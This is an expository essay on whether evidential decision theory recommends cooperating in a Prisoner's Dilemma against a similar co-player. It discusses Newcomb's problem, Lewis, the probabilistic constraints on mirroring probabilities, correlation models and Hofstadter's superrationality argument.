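# Evidential decision theory when a co-player's choice is correlated with one's own

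## The Prisoner's Dilemma between similar players

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Game theorists usually conclude that rational players who meet only once will defect. That conclusion is less secure when the players are alike, because someone who expects a similar person to reason similarly may treat their own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate too. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to cooperate.

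A player who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act they would be happiest to learn that they were going to perform. A player who follows its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), considers only what an act can cause. Philosophers often illustrate the disagreement with a short calculation in which the co-player has a fixed probability of making the same choice as the player. The calculation is easy, but it is harder to tell whether that probability is consistent with the player's other beliefs.

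### The game and its payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker added the name and the prison story for an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each leniency for confessing. A suspect who stays silent cooperates with the other suspect, and one who confesses defects.

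To simplify calculations, the table below replaces prison terms with small utilities, which measure how much a player values each outcome. C1 and D1 stand for the player's cooperation and defection, and C2 and D2 for the co-player's. Each cell lists the player's payoff first.

| | Co-player cooperates (C2) | Co-player defects (D2) |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates (C1) | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player defects (D1) | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

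The four payoffs have traditional names. A lone defector gets T, the temptation (here 3). Two cooperators each get R, the reward (2). Two defectors each get P, the punishment (1), and a lone cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff (0). Any symmetric game of this form with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

If the co-player cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the co-player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns 1 more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating. This argument for defecting does not depend on how likely the co-player is to cooperate.

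*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presents a version of the dilemma in which an agent plays against her psychological twin. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, but they decide in separate rooms and cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Twins who both reason by dominance therefore defect and get $1,000 each. Whether perfect twins must choose alike is a separate question, because the evidential case for cooperation requires only that the co-player is likely enough to make the same choice.

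### When the dominance argument is safe

Dominance arguments can go badly wrong, as an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows. A student deciding whether to study for an exam reasons that she would have more fun not studying if she is going to pass, and also if she is going to fail. She concludes that not studying is better either way, so she doesn't study.

Her mistake is to ignore that her chance of passing depends on whether she studies. She can account for this by comparing the expected utilities of studying and not studying. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose she has a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.2 chance if she does not. Let passing have a utility of 1 if she studies and 5 if she does not, and let failing have a utility of −8 if she studies and −2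 if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

The figures 0.9 and 0.2 are conditional probabilities. The probability of A given B, written P(A|B), is the probability that A and B are both true divided by the probability of B. It is the share of B's probability that falls on cases where A is also true. This definition gives no value when B has probability zero.

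Everyone agrees that the student should study, but the two theories differ over what was wrong with her first argument. According to evidential decision theory, passing was not *probabilistically* independent of studying, because learning that she was going to study would have changed the probability that she would pass. According to causal decision theory, passing was not *causally* independent of studying, because studying helps to bring it about. Both kinds of independence fail in her case, so it makes no practical difference which one matters. With a twin in another room, probabilistic independence can fail while causal independence holds, because the player's choice has no influence on what the twin does but may be excellent evidence of it.

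### The evidential calculation

Under EDT, a player works out the expected utility of each act with probabilities conditional on that act:

EU(C1) = P(C2|C1) × R + P(D2|C1) × S

EU(D1) = P(C2|D1) × T + P(D2|D1) × P

(The final P in the second line is the punishment payoff, not a probability.) The usual simplification is to suppose that the co-player has the same probability of matching whichever act the player chooses, so that P(C2|C1) = P(D2|D1) = p. Call p the mirroring probability. The probability of a mismatch is then 1 − p after either act, and the payoffs in the table give:

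EU(C1) = 2p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p

EU(D1) = 1 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 − 2p

Cooperation has the higher expected utility when 2p > 3 − 2p, or p > 3/4. When p is 0.8, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. When p is 1/2, the player's act gives no information about the co-player's choice, and defecting is worth 2 and cooperating 1.

In this table, a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the co-player does, and gains 2 if the co-player cooperates, whatever the player does. Evidential decision theory therefore favors cooperating only if cooperating, compared with defecting, raises the probability that the co-player cooperates by more than 1/2. The increase is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which exceeds 1/2 when p exceeds 3/4, the same threshold as before.

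For other payoffs, cooperation wins when pR + (1 − p)S is greater than pP + (1 − p)T. Collecting terms turns this into p(R − P) > (1 − p)(T − S), and so into

p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

The difference between the two mismatched payoffs, T − S, counts against cooperating, and the difference between the two matched payoffs, R − P, counts in favour. Since T − S is always larger in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold is always above one half, but how far above depends heavily on the payoffs. In the worked example in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, joint silence costs each player a year in prison and joint confession five years, while a lone confessor goes free and the silent partner serves eight. The threshold is then 8/12, or two thirds, so under the evidential rule a player who is 80 per cent confident of a match should stay silent. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares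 use, the threshold is only 0.5005.

### Why a causal decision theorist defects

Under CDT, the player also maximises expected utility, but with different weights. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, compare the two rules by dividing the world into factors that an act can influence and factors that it cannot. EDT weights the factors that the act cannot influence by their probability *given the act*, while CDT weights them by their unconditional probability, which is the same for every act. CDT has several formulations, some of which use the probabilities of statements about what would happen if the player were to act, but they agree in a case this simple.

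The co-player's choice is a factor of the second kind. Let q be the player's unconditional probability that the co-player will cooperate. Then cooperating is worth 2q, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Defecting is worth 1 more for every value of q. The calculation does not use the mirroring probability, so even a player who is certain of facing a perfect twin defects. With other payoffs, the advantage of defecting is q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S), which is positive in every Prisoner's Dilemma because T exceeds R and P exceeds S, the same inequalities that the dominance argument uses.

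A causal decision theorist can accept that cooperating with a twin would be good news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* calls such cooperation "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to produce one.

### Lewis's comparison with Newcomb's problem

The same disagreement arises over a puzzle with only one human player. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes dominates, since it yields an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains, but taking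 only the opaque box is better news, because it is evidence that the box contains the $1,000,000.

David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. He first gave the dilemma new payoffs. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars or decline it, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* declines. This is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, with taking the thousand as defection. Lewis then removed from Newcomb's problem whatever he thought inessential. The prediction need not come before the choice, provided that the choice cannot affect it. Nobody need make a prediction at all, so long as the million depends on some process that *could* be used to predict the choice. One such process is watching what a replica of the chooser, even a poor one, does in the same situation. The most readily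 available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner. Lewis concluded that the dilemma is "two Newcomb Problems side by side, one per prisoner."

Even a poor replica can make the two theories conflict. Lewis averaged two conditional probabilities: the probability of a match if the player takes the thousand, and the probability of a match if the player declines it. The theories conflict when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. The table with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 has the same structure. The gain from defecting is 1 and the gain from the co-player's cooperation is 2, so r is one half and the threshold is again 3/4. Lewis's formula does not require the two conditional probabilities to be equal.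 With these payoffs, a player who puts P(C2|C1) at 0.9 and P(D2|D1) at 0.65 cooperates by the evidential rule, because the expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.7 for defecting, even though 0.65 is below 3/4.

Lewis would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and would defect however alike the prisoners were. If he was right that the two problems share a structure, arguments about the boxes also apply to the twins. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whether or not the million was there. Similarly, a friend who knew the co-player's choice would advise defecting. Defenders of EDT answer that people who take one box nearly always end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that people who fly business class are richer too, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. Neither side has won this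 exchange. Isaacs and Levinstein think EDT is mistaken for other reasons, but they do not think its verdict in Newcomb's problem is enough to refute it.

Several philosophers deny that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have argued that they differ in important ways, and Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, rejects even the "side by side" version of the claim. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, and Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, defend Lewis against Bermúdez. Bermúdez objects that the comparison works only if the prisoners are highly confident of being good replicas of each other, and that they then cannot take the two mismatched outcomes seriously. A game with only two live outcomes, he argues, is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Badici replies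 that Lewis never required high confidence, and the evidential argument does not need it. A player with p at 0.8 assigns a one-in-five chance to a mismatch and still has an evidential reason to cooperate. Bermúdez also argues that the prisoners face a strategic choice, whose rationality depends on what another chooser rationally does, whereas someone facing the boxes deals only with a fixed environment. Badici replies that a predictor can count as a player who prefers true predictions to false ones. That reply seems less decisive, because the predictor, unlike the other prisoner, has no stake in the money.

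Howard Sobel made a narrower point, which matters more for the calculation with p. A player can be nearly certain that the co-player will match without both conditional probabilities of matching being high. Suppose a player is 99 per cent sure of cooperating and, on separate grounds, 99 per cent sure that the co-player will cooperate. The probability that they match is then about 98 per cent. But even if the player defects, the co-player is still 99 per cent likely to cooperate, so P(D2|D1) is only 0.01. Defecting is worth 2.98 by the evidential rule and cooperating 1.98. Badici accepts such cases but denies that they count against Lewis, for whom a good replica is someone who reasons the same way, not merely someone who will probably do the same thing.

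So the mirroring probability cannot be inferred from how often two players are expected to agree. It stands for two conditional probabilities, each a ratio of other probabilities the player holds, and some of those may change while the player is deciding. For example, a player who starts undecided and then leans towards defecting becomes less confident that they will cooperate. Can p stay at 0.8 as this happens, and if so, how must the player's beliefs about the co-player change?

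## What a fixed mirroring probability requires of the other probabilities

A player with a mirroring probability p of 0.8 also has beliefs about how likely they and the co-player each are to cooperate. The rules of probability tie these beliefs to p, so fixing p limits how the player can change them. This restriction is mild for one player considered alone, but becomes severe if both players are equally likely to cooperate.

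### Why the matching probabilities can add up to more than 1

When p is 0.8, P(C2|C1) and P(D2|D1) are both 0.8, so they add up to 1.6. It may seem that they should add up to 1, since the co-player must either cooperate or defect and cannot do both. If they should, the usual calculation breaks the rule of additivity, which says that the probability of either of two incompatible events happening is the sum of their separate probabilities.

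But additivity applies to probabilities under a single condition. Given that the player cooperates, the co-player cooperates with probability 0.8 and defects with probability 0.2. Given that the player defects, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Each pair adds up to 1. The total in the objection combines one number from each pair, and no rule of probability limits such a total to 1. Similarly, a medical test might give the right result for 90 per cent of people who have a disease and 95 per cent of people who do not, even though the two percentages add up to more than 100.

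The total is in fact a useful number. Because P(D2|D1) equals 1 − P(C2|D1),

P(C2|C1) + P(D2|D1) = 1 + [P(C2|C1) − P(C2|D1)].

The difference in square brackets is the amount by which cooperating, compared with defecting, raises the probability that the co-player cooperates. If the total is exactly 1, the player's act is no evidence about the co-player's, so requiring a total of 1 amounts to assuming that the choices are independent. EDT favours cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the total is above 1. With the standard payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Lewis's condition for a conflict between the two decision theories amounts to a total above 1.5.

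### How a player's forecast of the co-player must move

Let x be the player's act credence, which is the probability they give to their own cooperation before choosing. The co-player's cooperation can come about in two ways, alongside the player's cooperation or alongside the player's defection. The law of total probability adds up the two:

P(C2) = P(C2|C1)P(C1) + P(C2|D1)P(D1)

With a fixed mirroring probability this becomes

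P(C2) = px + (1 − p)(1 − x) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)x.

When p is 0.8, P(C2) is 0.2 + 0.6x, so it always lies between 0.2 and 0.8. An undecided player, with x at 0.5, gives the co-player a 0.5 chance of cooperating. If the player then leans towards defecting and x falls to 0.3, P(C2) must fall to 0.38. So p can stay at 0.8 while the player deliberates, provided that P(C2) changes by six tenths as much as x.

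A player who also has a firm view of the co-player loses this freedom. Let q again be the unconditional probability that the co-player cooperates, and suppose that the player holds it at some value, perhaps after watching how strangers play. Solving the equation for x gives

x = (q − 1 + p) / (2p − 1).

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.7, x must be 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Even if the player has not thought about their own act, they must think they will probably cooperate to be consistent with p and q. If q is 0.9, the formula gives a value above 1, so no act credence is compatible with both numbers. (When p is exactly 1/2, q must also be 1/2, and x can be anything.) An author who freely chooses p to illustrate EDT and q to illustrate CDT has therefore either settled how likely the player is to cooperate or given the player inconsistent probabilities.

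If x is 1/2, P(C2) is also 1/2, whatever p is. A player who is undecided but thinks that most people defect therefore cannot have a fixed mirroring probability. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes such players more flexibly. Two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, can each leave in place a $1,000,000 payment to the other or replace it with a $1,000 payment to herself. While Alice thinks she is equally likely to do either, her probability that Sue will cooperate goes up by δ on the supposition that she herself cooperates and down by δ on the supposition that she herself defects. If that probability starts at 0.3 and δ is 0.2, Alice has a 0.5 chance of a match if she cooperates and a 0.9 chance if she defects. Neal points out that the two chances are equal if the starting probability is 1/2. With these payoffs, EDT favours cooperating whenever δ exceeds 0.0005, whatever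 the starting probability, though Neal thinks that Alice should defect.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Decision*, turned a constraint of this kind into a complaint about Newcomb problems in general. His own evidential theory, which he published in 1965, needs only the probabilities of the states given the acts, and these leave the probability of each act open. But descriptions of Newcomb problems usually make the act a good predictor of the state *and* the state a good predictor of the act. Those probabilities jointly determine the odds on the act. In the notation of the Prisoner's Dilemma,

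P(C1)/P(D1) = [P(C1|C2) × P(C2|D1)] / [P(D1|C2) × P(C2|C1)].

Jeffrey concluded that such problems contain too much information to be well posed as decision problems. That seems too strong, since the formula gives the player's credence in their act only at one moment, and people can have a view about what they will do while still deciding. The difficulty arises if all the numbers on the right of the formula are supposed to stay fixed while the player decides, because the credence on the left then cannot change either.

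In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the players are alike, it seems that each should mirror the other to the same degree, which fixes these numbers, with P(C1|C2) also equal to p. The player's odds of cooperating are then p(1 − p) divided by (1 − p)p, which is 1, so the player must consider cooperating and defecting equally likely.

### Two players who are equally likely to cooperate

The same restriction follows from a weaker assumption. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a symmetric game, meaning that it looks the same to each player if they swap places. If nothing else distinguishes the players, it is natural to give them the same probability of cooperating. Suppose, then, that one joint distribution (an assignment of probabilities to all four combinations of choices) makes P(C1) and P(C2) both equal to x. Putting x for P(C2) in the equation above gives:

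x = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)x

0 = (1 − p) + (2p − 2)x

0 = (1 − p)(1 − 2x)

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so either p is 1 or x is 1/2. If p is 1, the players mirror each other perfectly and x can have any value. Otherwise, a fixed mirroring probability is possible only if each player is as likely to cooperate as to defect.

If the players are equally likely to cooperate, the two kinds of mismatch, where only the player cooperates and where only the co-player does, must be equally probable. But a fixed p also makes a mismatch as likely when the player cooperates as when the player defects. Both conditions can hold only if the player is as likely to cooperate as to defect, or if the probability of a mismatch is zero.

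For example, suppose that 200 people play in 100 pairs, and that 180 cooperate and 20 defect. Cooperators and defectors cannot both have a 0.8 chance of facing someone who made the same choice. If cooperators had that chance, 36 of them would have to face defectors, but there are only 20 defectors. If defectors had it, only 4 of them would face cooperators, so 176 of the 180 cooperators would face other cooperators, a chance of about 0.98.

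It is possible for 80 of the 100 *pairs* to match. The other 20 pairs then contain one defector each, and these are all the defectors, so every defector has faced a cooperator. Anyone who mistook the 80 per cent match rate for a mirroring probability of 0.8 would conclude that EDT favours cooperating, but in this population defectors earn 3 each and cooperators earn about 1.78 on average. Neal reports that Isaac Levi made a similar point in 1975 about the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

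A predictor can nonetheless have a fixed accuracy where a fellow prisoner cannot. Even if 90 per cent of people take one box, a predictor can be right about exactly 80 per cent of them and 80 per cent of the rest. It will then predict one box 74 per cent of the time, which need not match the 90 per cent who take one box. According to Neal, a predictor can make its accuracy equal for both groups by suitable randomising. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the two matching probabilities "are whatever they are", and nobody can adjust them. The equal accuracies in the usual statement of Newcomb's problem therefore do not carry over automatically to the prisoners. This does not undermine Lewis's claim that the two problems share a structure, since his condition uses the average of the two matching probabilities.

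The proof assumes that a single probability function covers both players' choices, that each player has the same probability of cooperating under that function, and that p is the same after either act. It assumes nothing about the payoffs, EDT or why the choices are correlated. Setting x to 1, so that cooperation is certain, does not avoid the result. The usual definition then gives no value for P(D2|D1), but even if the player supplies one, P(C2) equals p, and since P(C2) must also equal x, p must be 1.

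The proof does not apply to two people who each have their own probabilities. Suppose each player is 90 per cent confident of cooperating and has a mirroring probability of 0.8. Each then gives the other a 0.74 chance of cooperating. The players are perfect counterparts, and both are consistent. But each must be more confident of their own cooperation than of the other's, which is reasonable only if they know something about themselves that they do not know about the other. This difference is impossible in models that use one distribution for everybody. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) uses a joint belief about all agents' actions to represent the choices of many similar agents who cannot communicate. He assumes that beliefs depend only on an agent's type. Two agents of the same type then have the same probability of cooperating, so the proof applies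 to them.

Keeping p fixed causes a problem when the co-player also uses the player's probabilities. With p at 0.8 and x at 0.9, the joint distribution is as follows.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Player defects | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1 |

In each row, the co-player matches the player with probability 0.8. The columns give the reverse conditional probabilities, which matter to the co-player. P(C1|C2) is 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97, and P(D1|D2) is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. So if the co-player defects, the player has probably cooperated.

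Under EDT, the player should cooperate, because cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. The co-player should defect, because for them cooperating is worth about 1.95 and defecting about 2.38. Their best choices differ even though they face the same payoffs and share the same probabilities. With p at 0.8, both should cooperate only if x lies between about 0.26 and 0.74. A fixed mirroring probability makes the co-player equally likely to match either act by the player, but it does not guarantee that the player is equally likely to match either act by the co-player.

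### Holding the correlation fixed instead

A symmetric model needs a different constant. The natural candidate is the correlation coefficient, ρ, which measures how closely the two choices go together and equals 0 for independent choices and 1 for perfect matching. When both players cooperate with probability x, it has a simple meaning:

ρ = P(C2|C1) − P(C2|D1)

This difference also appeared in the discussion of additivity. If the players' probabilities of cooperating are unequal, it is a regression coefficient, as Jeffrey notes, rather than the correlation, and its value can be different for the player and the co-player. In the table above, it is 0.6 for the player and 0.28 for the co-player.

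Combining the definition of ρ with the law of total probability, and setting P(C2) equal to x, gives the two matching probabilities:

P(C2|C1) = x + ρ(1 − x)

P(D2|D1) = (1 − x) + ρx

Biologists have long used this model. In 1921, Sewall Wright used the correlation coefficient to measure how closely mates resemble each other in some trait. Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman later showed that Wright's coefficient ρ can equivalently be described as the fraction of the population that is certain to meet its own type, while everyone else meets a partner at random. *Evolution of Social Behavior* (Bergstrom 2002) applies this description to cooperation. A co-player copies the player's act with probability ρ and acts like a random member of the population with probability 1 − ρ. The chance of a match after cooperating is then ρ + (1 − ρ)x, which is the first formula in another form. ρ can be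 positive at every value of x, but it can't be strongly negative at every value, because two players who are both very likely to cooperate cannot often differ.

With ρ at 0.6 and the standard payoffs, the figures for three values of x are:

| Probability that each player cooperates (x) | Chance of a match if the player cooperates | Chance of a match if the player defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
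|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.92 | 1.72 |

Both matching probabilities are 0.8 in the middle row, where x is 1/2, just as the proof requires. In the other rows, the player is more likely to find a match by doing what most people do. The value of each act changes with x, but cooperating is always worth 0.2 more. In general,

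EU(C1) = 2x + 2ρ − 2ρx

EU(D1) = 1 + 2x − 2ρx

and the difference is 2ρ − 1. With the standard payoffs, EDT therefore favours cooperating whenever ρ exceeds 1/2, whatever the value of x.

This partly justifies the usual calculation. The old threshold was a mirroring probability of 3/4, which makes the difference between P(C2|C1) and P(C2|D1) equal to 1/2. Using a fixed p for two symmetric players describes them wrongly unless x is 1/2, but it still gives the right verdict for this table.

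The threshold is also an instance of Hamilton's rule in biology, which says that natural selection favours helping a relative if br > c, where b is the benefit to the relative, c is what the helper gives up and r is how closely the two are related. In the standard payoffs, a cooperator gives up 1 to provide the other player with 2, so r must exceed 1/2. Bergstrom shows that if children copy the behaviour of one parent at random, and the parents do not choose each other for similarity, the correlation between full siblings is exactly 1/2, so siblings would be at the threshold. Hamilton's rule describes which behaviour spreads, whether or not anybody treats their own act as evidence, so it supports the algebra of the fixed-correlation model but not EDT as a theory of rational choice.

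Lopsided matching probabilities look less strange in this model. Neal considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prediction has a 0.2 chance of being correct if the player takes one box and a 0.9 chance if the player takes both. The average is 0.55, high enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, but Neal wonders whether supporters of EDT would leave $1,000 behind when they are 80 per cent confident that the opaque box will be empty. He suspects that they would cooperate more readily in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same numbers. The fixed-correlation model gives those numbers for two prisoners who each have a one-in-nine chance of cooperating and whose choices have a correlation of 0.1. Both players are unlikely to cooperate, but the co-player is twice as likely to do so if the player cooperates as if the player defects.

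### Payoffs for which the act credence matters

With other payoffs, the threshold for ρ can depend on x. Iyer and Killingback (2020), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions*, derive the difference between the payoffs to cooperators and defectors for any symmetric game with two acts. In the notation used here, it is

EU(C1) − EU(D1) = ρ(R − P) − (1 − ρ)[x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S)].

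If the co-player copies the player, cooperating earns the reward instead of the punishment, a gain of R − P. If the co-player acts independently, cooperating loses T − R against a cooperator and P − S against a defector. In the standard table both losses are 1, so the expected loss doesn't depend on how likely an independent co-player is to cooperate, but it does when the two losses differ.

The losses differ in the earlier example with prison terms, which also appears in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. There, staying silent costs an extra year if the partner stays silent, and an extra three years if the partner confesses. The gain from joint silence over joint confession is four years. EDT therefore favours silence when

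ρ > (3 − 2x) / (7 − 2x).

The threshold falls from 3/7 when x is close to 0 to 1/3 when x is 1/2, and to 1/5 when x is close to 1. With a correlation of 0.3, a player who is 10 per cent likely to stay silent should confess, and a player who is 90 per cent likely to stay silent should stay silent. The recommendation changes from confessing to staying silent when x is about 0.64.

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, another common choice, the threshold rises with x instead of falling. Defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and the threshold is (1 + x)/(3 + x), which goes from 1/3 at x = 0 to 1/2 at x = 1. If ρ is 0.4, EDT favours cooperating only for players who are less than one third likely to cooperate.

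With the prison terms, the threshold for p was two thirds. For symmetric players, that corresponds to a correlation of 1/3, which is the correct threshold only when x is 1/2. So when T − R differs from P − S, the usual calculation with a single p can give the wrong verdict about symmetric players unless they are equally likely to choose either act.

The correlation may also change with x. Bergstrom describes a population in which people can choose their partners but can tell cooperators from defectors only by unreliable labels. Everyone prefers a partner labelled as a cooperator, so people end up with partners who share their label. The resulting correlation is positive when the population is mixed, but it shrinks to zero as either type takes over. When nearly everyone cooperates, for example, most people labelled as defectors are cooperators, and a true defector will usually meet one of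 them. Fixing ρ is consistent with symmetry, but it is an assumption about how the players came to be alike.

### Should the conditional probabilities stay the same?

The laws of probability restrict what a player can believe at one moment, but they do not determine how those beliefs should change when x does. A common way to update them is Jeffrey's rule, which relies on a condition that Jeffrey called rigidity. Under rigidity, when the probabilities of several exclusive possibilities change, the probability of anything else *given* each possibility stays the same. The new probability of any other event is then the average of its old conditional probabilities, weighted by the new probabilities of the possibilities.

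Jeffrey proposed the rule for cases where people learn something that they cannot put into words. He and his wife once saw a man on Broadway surrounded by police and cameramen, and gradually became sure that the man was Mayor Dinkins, though they could not have listed the sensations that convinced them. Ordinary updating, in which a person becomes certain of some evidence, is the special case where one possibility gets a probability of 1. Jeffrey points out in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that even this is correct only if rigidity holds, meaning that the probability of every other proposition given the evidence is the same after the update as before.

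Applied to the player's own act, rigidity means that P(C2|C1) and P(C2|D1) stay the same as x changes. Jeffrey argued that we should expect this in a normal decision. A person making a decision treats the change as starting with the probabilities of their acts, and their other beliefs follow. The expected utilities of the acts then stay the same during deliberation, so the player can compare them at any point.

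However, except under perfect mirroring, a rigid pair of conditional probabilities makes the players equally likely to cooperate at no more than one value of x. If P(C2|C1) is 0.96 and P(C2|D1) is 0.36, as in the last row of the fixed-correlation table, that value is 0.9. Suppose the player then becomes undecided, and x drops to 0.5. If the conditional probabilities are rigid, the co-player's probability of cooperating falls to 0.66, which no longer equals x. If the player instead keeps ρ at 0.6 and the two probabilities of cooperating equal, the co-player's falls to 0.5, and both conditional probabilities have to change.

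Which of these is reasonable depends on why x changed. If the player noticed something specific to their own situation, there is no reason for the forecast of the co-player to fall as far as x did, but perhaps it should if the player thought of an argument that the co-player is sure to think of too. The fixed-correlation model therefore seems better suited to comparing pairs of players with different values of x than to following one player's changes of mind.

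Jeffrey also used rigidity to explain what it is to regard one thing as a cause of another. Someone who thinks that A promotes B will keep the probabilities of B given A and of B given not-A the same as A becomes more or less likely. If A and B have a common cause instead, the probabilities conditional on that cause stay the same, and the probability of B given A changes as the probability of A does. He thought this was the flaw in Douglas Hofstadter's argument that prisoners who think alike should cooperate. Hofstadter compared the prisoners to bright children doing the same sum separately, each of whom can expect the other to get the same answer. Jeffrey replied that the probability that one child gets a particular answer, given that the other does, changes with the probability that the other does.

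Suppose two players are of the same type, either cooperative or uncooperative. Each cooperates with probability 0.9 if the type is cooperative and 0.1 if it is uncooperative. Given their type, their choices are independent. If the two types are equally likely, x is 0.5, both matching probabilities are 0.82, and the correlation is 0.64. With the standard payoffs, EDT then favours cooperating.

The value of x could rise to 0.82 for different reasons. If the player has come to favour cooperating and the probabilities given each act stay the same, the chance of a match is still 0.82 after either act, so cooperating is worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36. If the player has instead become 90 per cent sure of being the cooperative type, the probabilities given each *type* stay the same. The chance of a match then becomes 0.89 after cooperating and 0.5 after defecting, and the correlation falls to 0.39,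 because the player already knows most of what they could learn from their act. Cooperating is then worth 1.78 and defecting 2, so EDT favours defecting.

Jeffrey made the same point about Newcomb's problem with an urn that contains one-box and two-box tickets in unknown proportions. One draw determines the choice and another, independent draw determines the prediction. While the agent knows nothing about the proportions, the correlation between the draws is 1/3. The correlation falls towards zero as the agent becomes convinced that nearly all the tickets are for two boxes. Once it is below 1/1000, EDT recommends taking both boxes.

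Jeffrey thought that a prisoner whose probabilities change in this second way is finding out which disposition is already moving them rather than making a decision, and he did not conclude that the prisoners should defect. His description fits a player who only observes their own leanings. It fits less well if the player can still decide against them, because in the two-type model nothing the player learns about their type can raise x above 0.9, whereas a firm decision to cooperate can bring it close to 1.

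## Perfect mirroring and arguments from symmetry

The constraint on p does not apply to players who mirror each other perfectly. With the standard payoffs, EDT favours cooperating, which is worth 2, over defecting, which is worth 1. But a player needs some reason to be certain that the choices will match. Some writers have tried to derive this certainty from the symmetry of the game and the rationality of the players, without assuming that the players are copies of each other or have even met.

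### From the same situation to the same choice

These writers rely on the mirror principle, the claim that two rational players in the same decision situation will make the same choice. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, credits it to Lawrence Davis (1977) and Roy Sorensen (1985). Anatol Rapoport had put forward the same kind of argument in 1966, according to Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, but he did not press it strongly and later supported a different solution. The argument has five steps:

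1. The Prisoner's Dilemma is symmetric, and both players are rational and know this about each other, so they are in the same decision situation.
2. Rational players in the same decision situation make the same choice.
3. So the players will either both cooperate or both defect.
4. Each player prefers joint cooperation to joint defection.
5. So it is rational for each player to cooperate.

The best-known version of the argument from symmetry comes from Hofstadter's 1983 column in *Scientific American*, reprinted with a postscript in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). He argued that if reasoning determines an answer, everyone who reasons well will reach it independently, as schoolchildren do when they divide 507 by 13 and get 39. A player who sees this knows that either all rational players will cooperate or all will defect, and only has to ask which would be better. Hofstadter called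 players superrational if they are rational, count on one another to be rational, count on one another to count on this, and so on.

Hofstadter tried the prisoner's dilemma on twenty friends. Each sent in a single choice, which applied to their games with all nineteen others. When two players both cooperated, each earned $3, and when both defected, each earned $1. When their choices differed, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and six cooperated and earned $15 each. Some cooperators had reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's argument. One did not want to go on record as a defector, and another had flipped a coin. The result suggests that bright people in a symmetric game often make different choices, though it does not refute an argument about ideal reasoners.

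### Testing the steps

Step 1 requires the two players to be in the same decision situation, which means they must have the same beliefs, including beliefs about each other, as well as identical payoffs. Hofstadter's friends all read the same letter, but he later wished he had stressed in it that everyone was rational. Howard points out that even this assumption is unclear without a definition of "rational". A causal and an evidential decision theorist may both consider themselves rational, read the same payoff table and choose differently. The players therefore need to know that they share a theory of rational choice, but the argument was supposed to help decide which theory is right.

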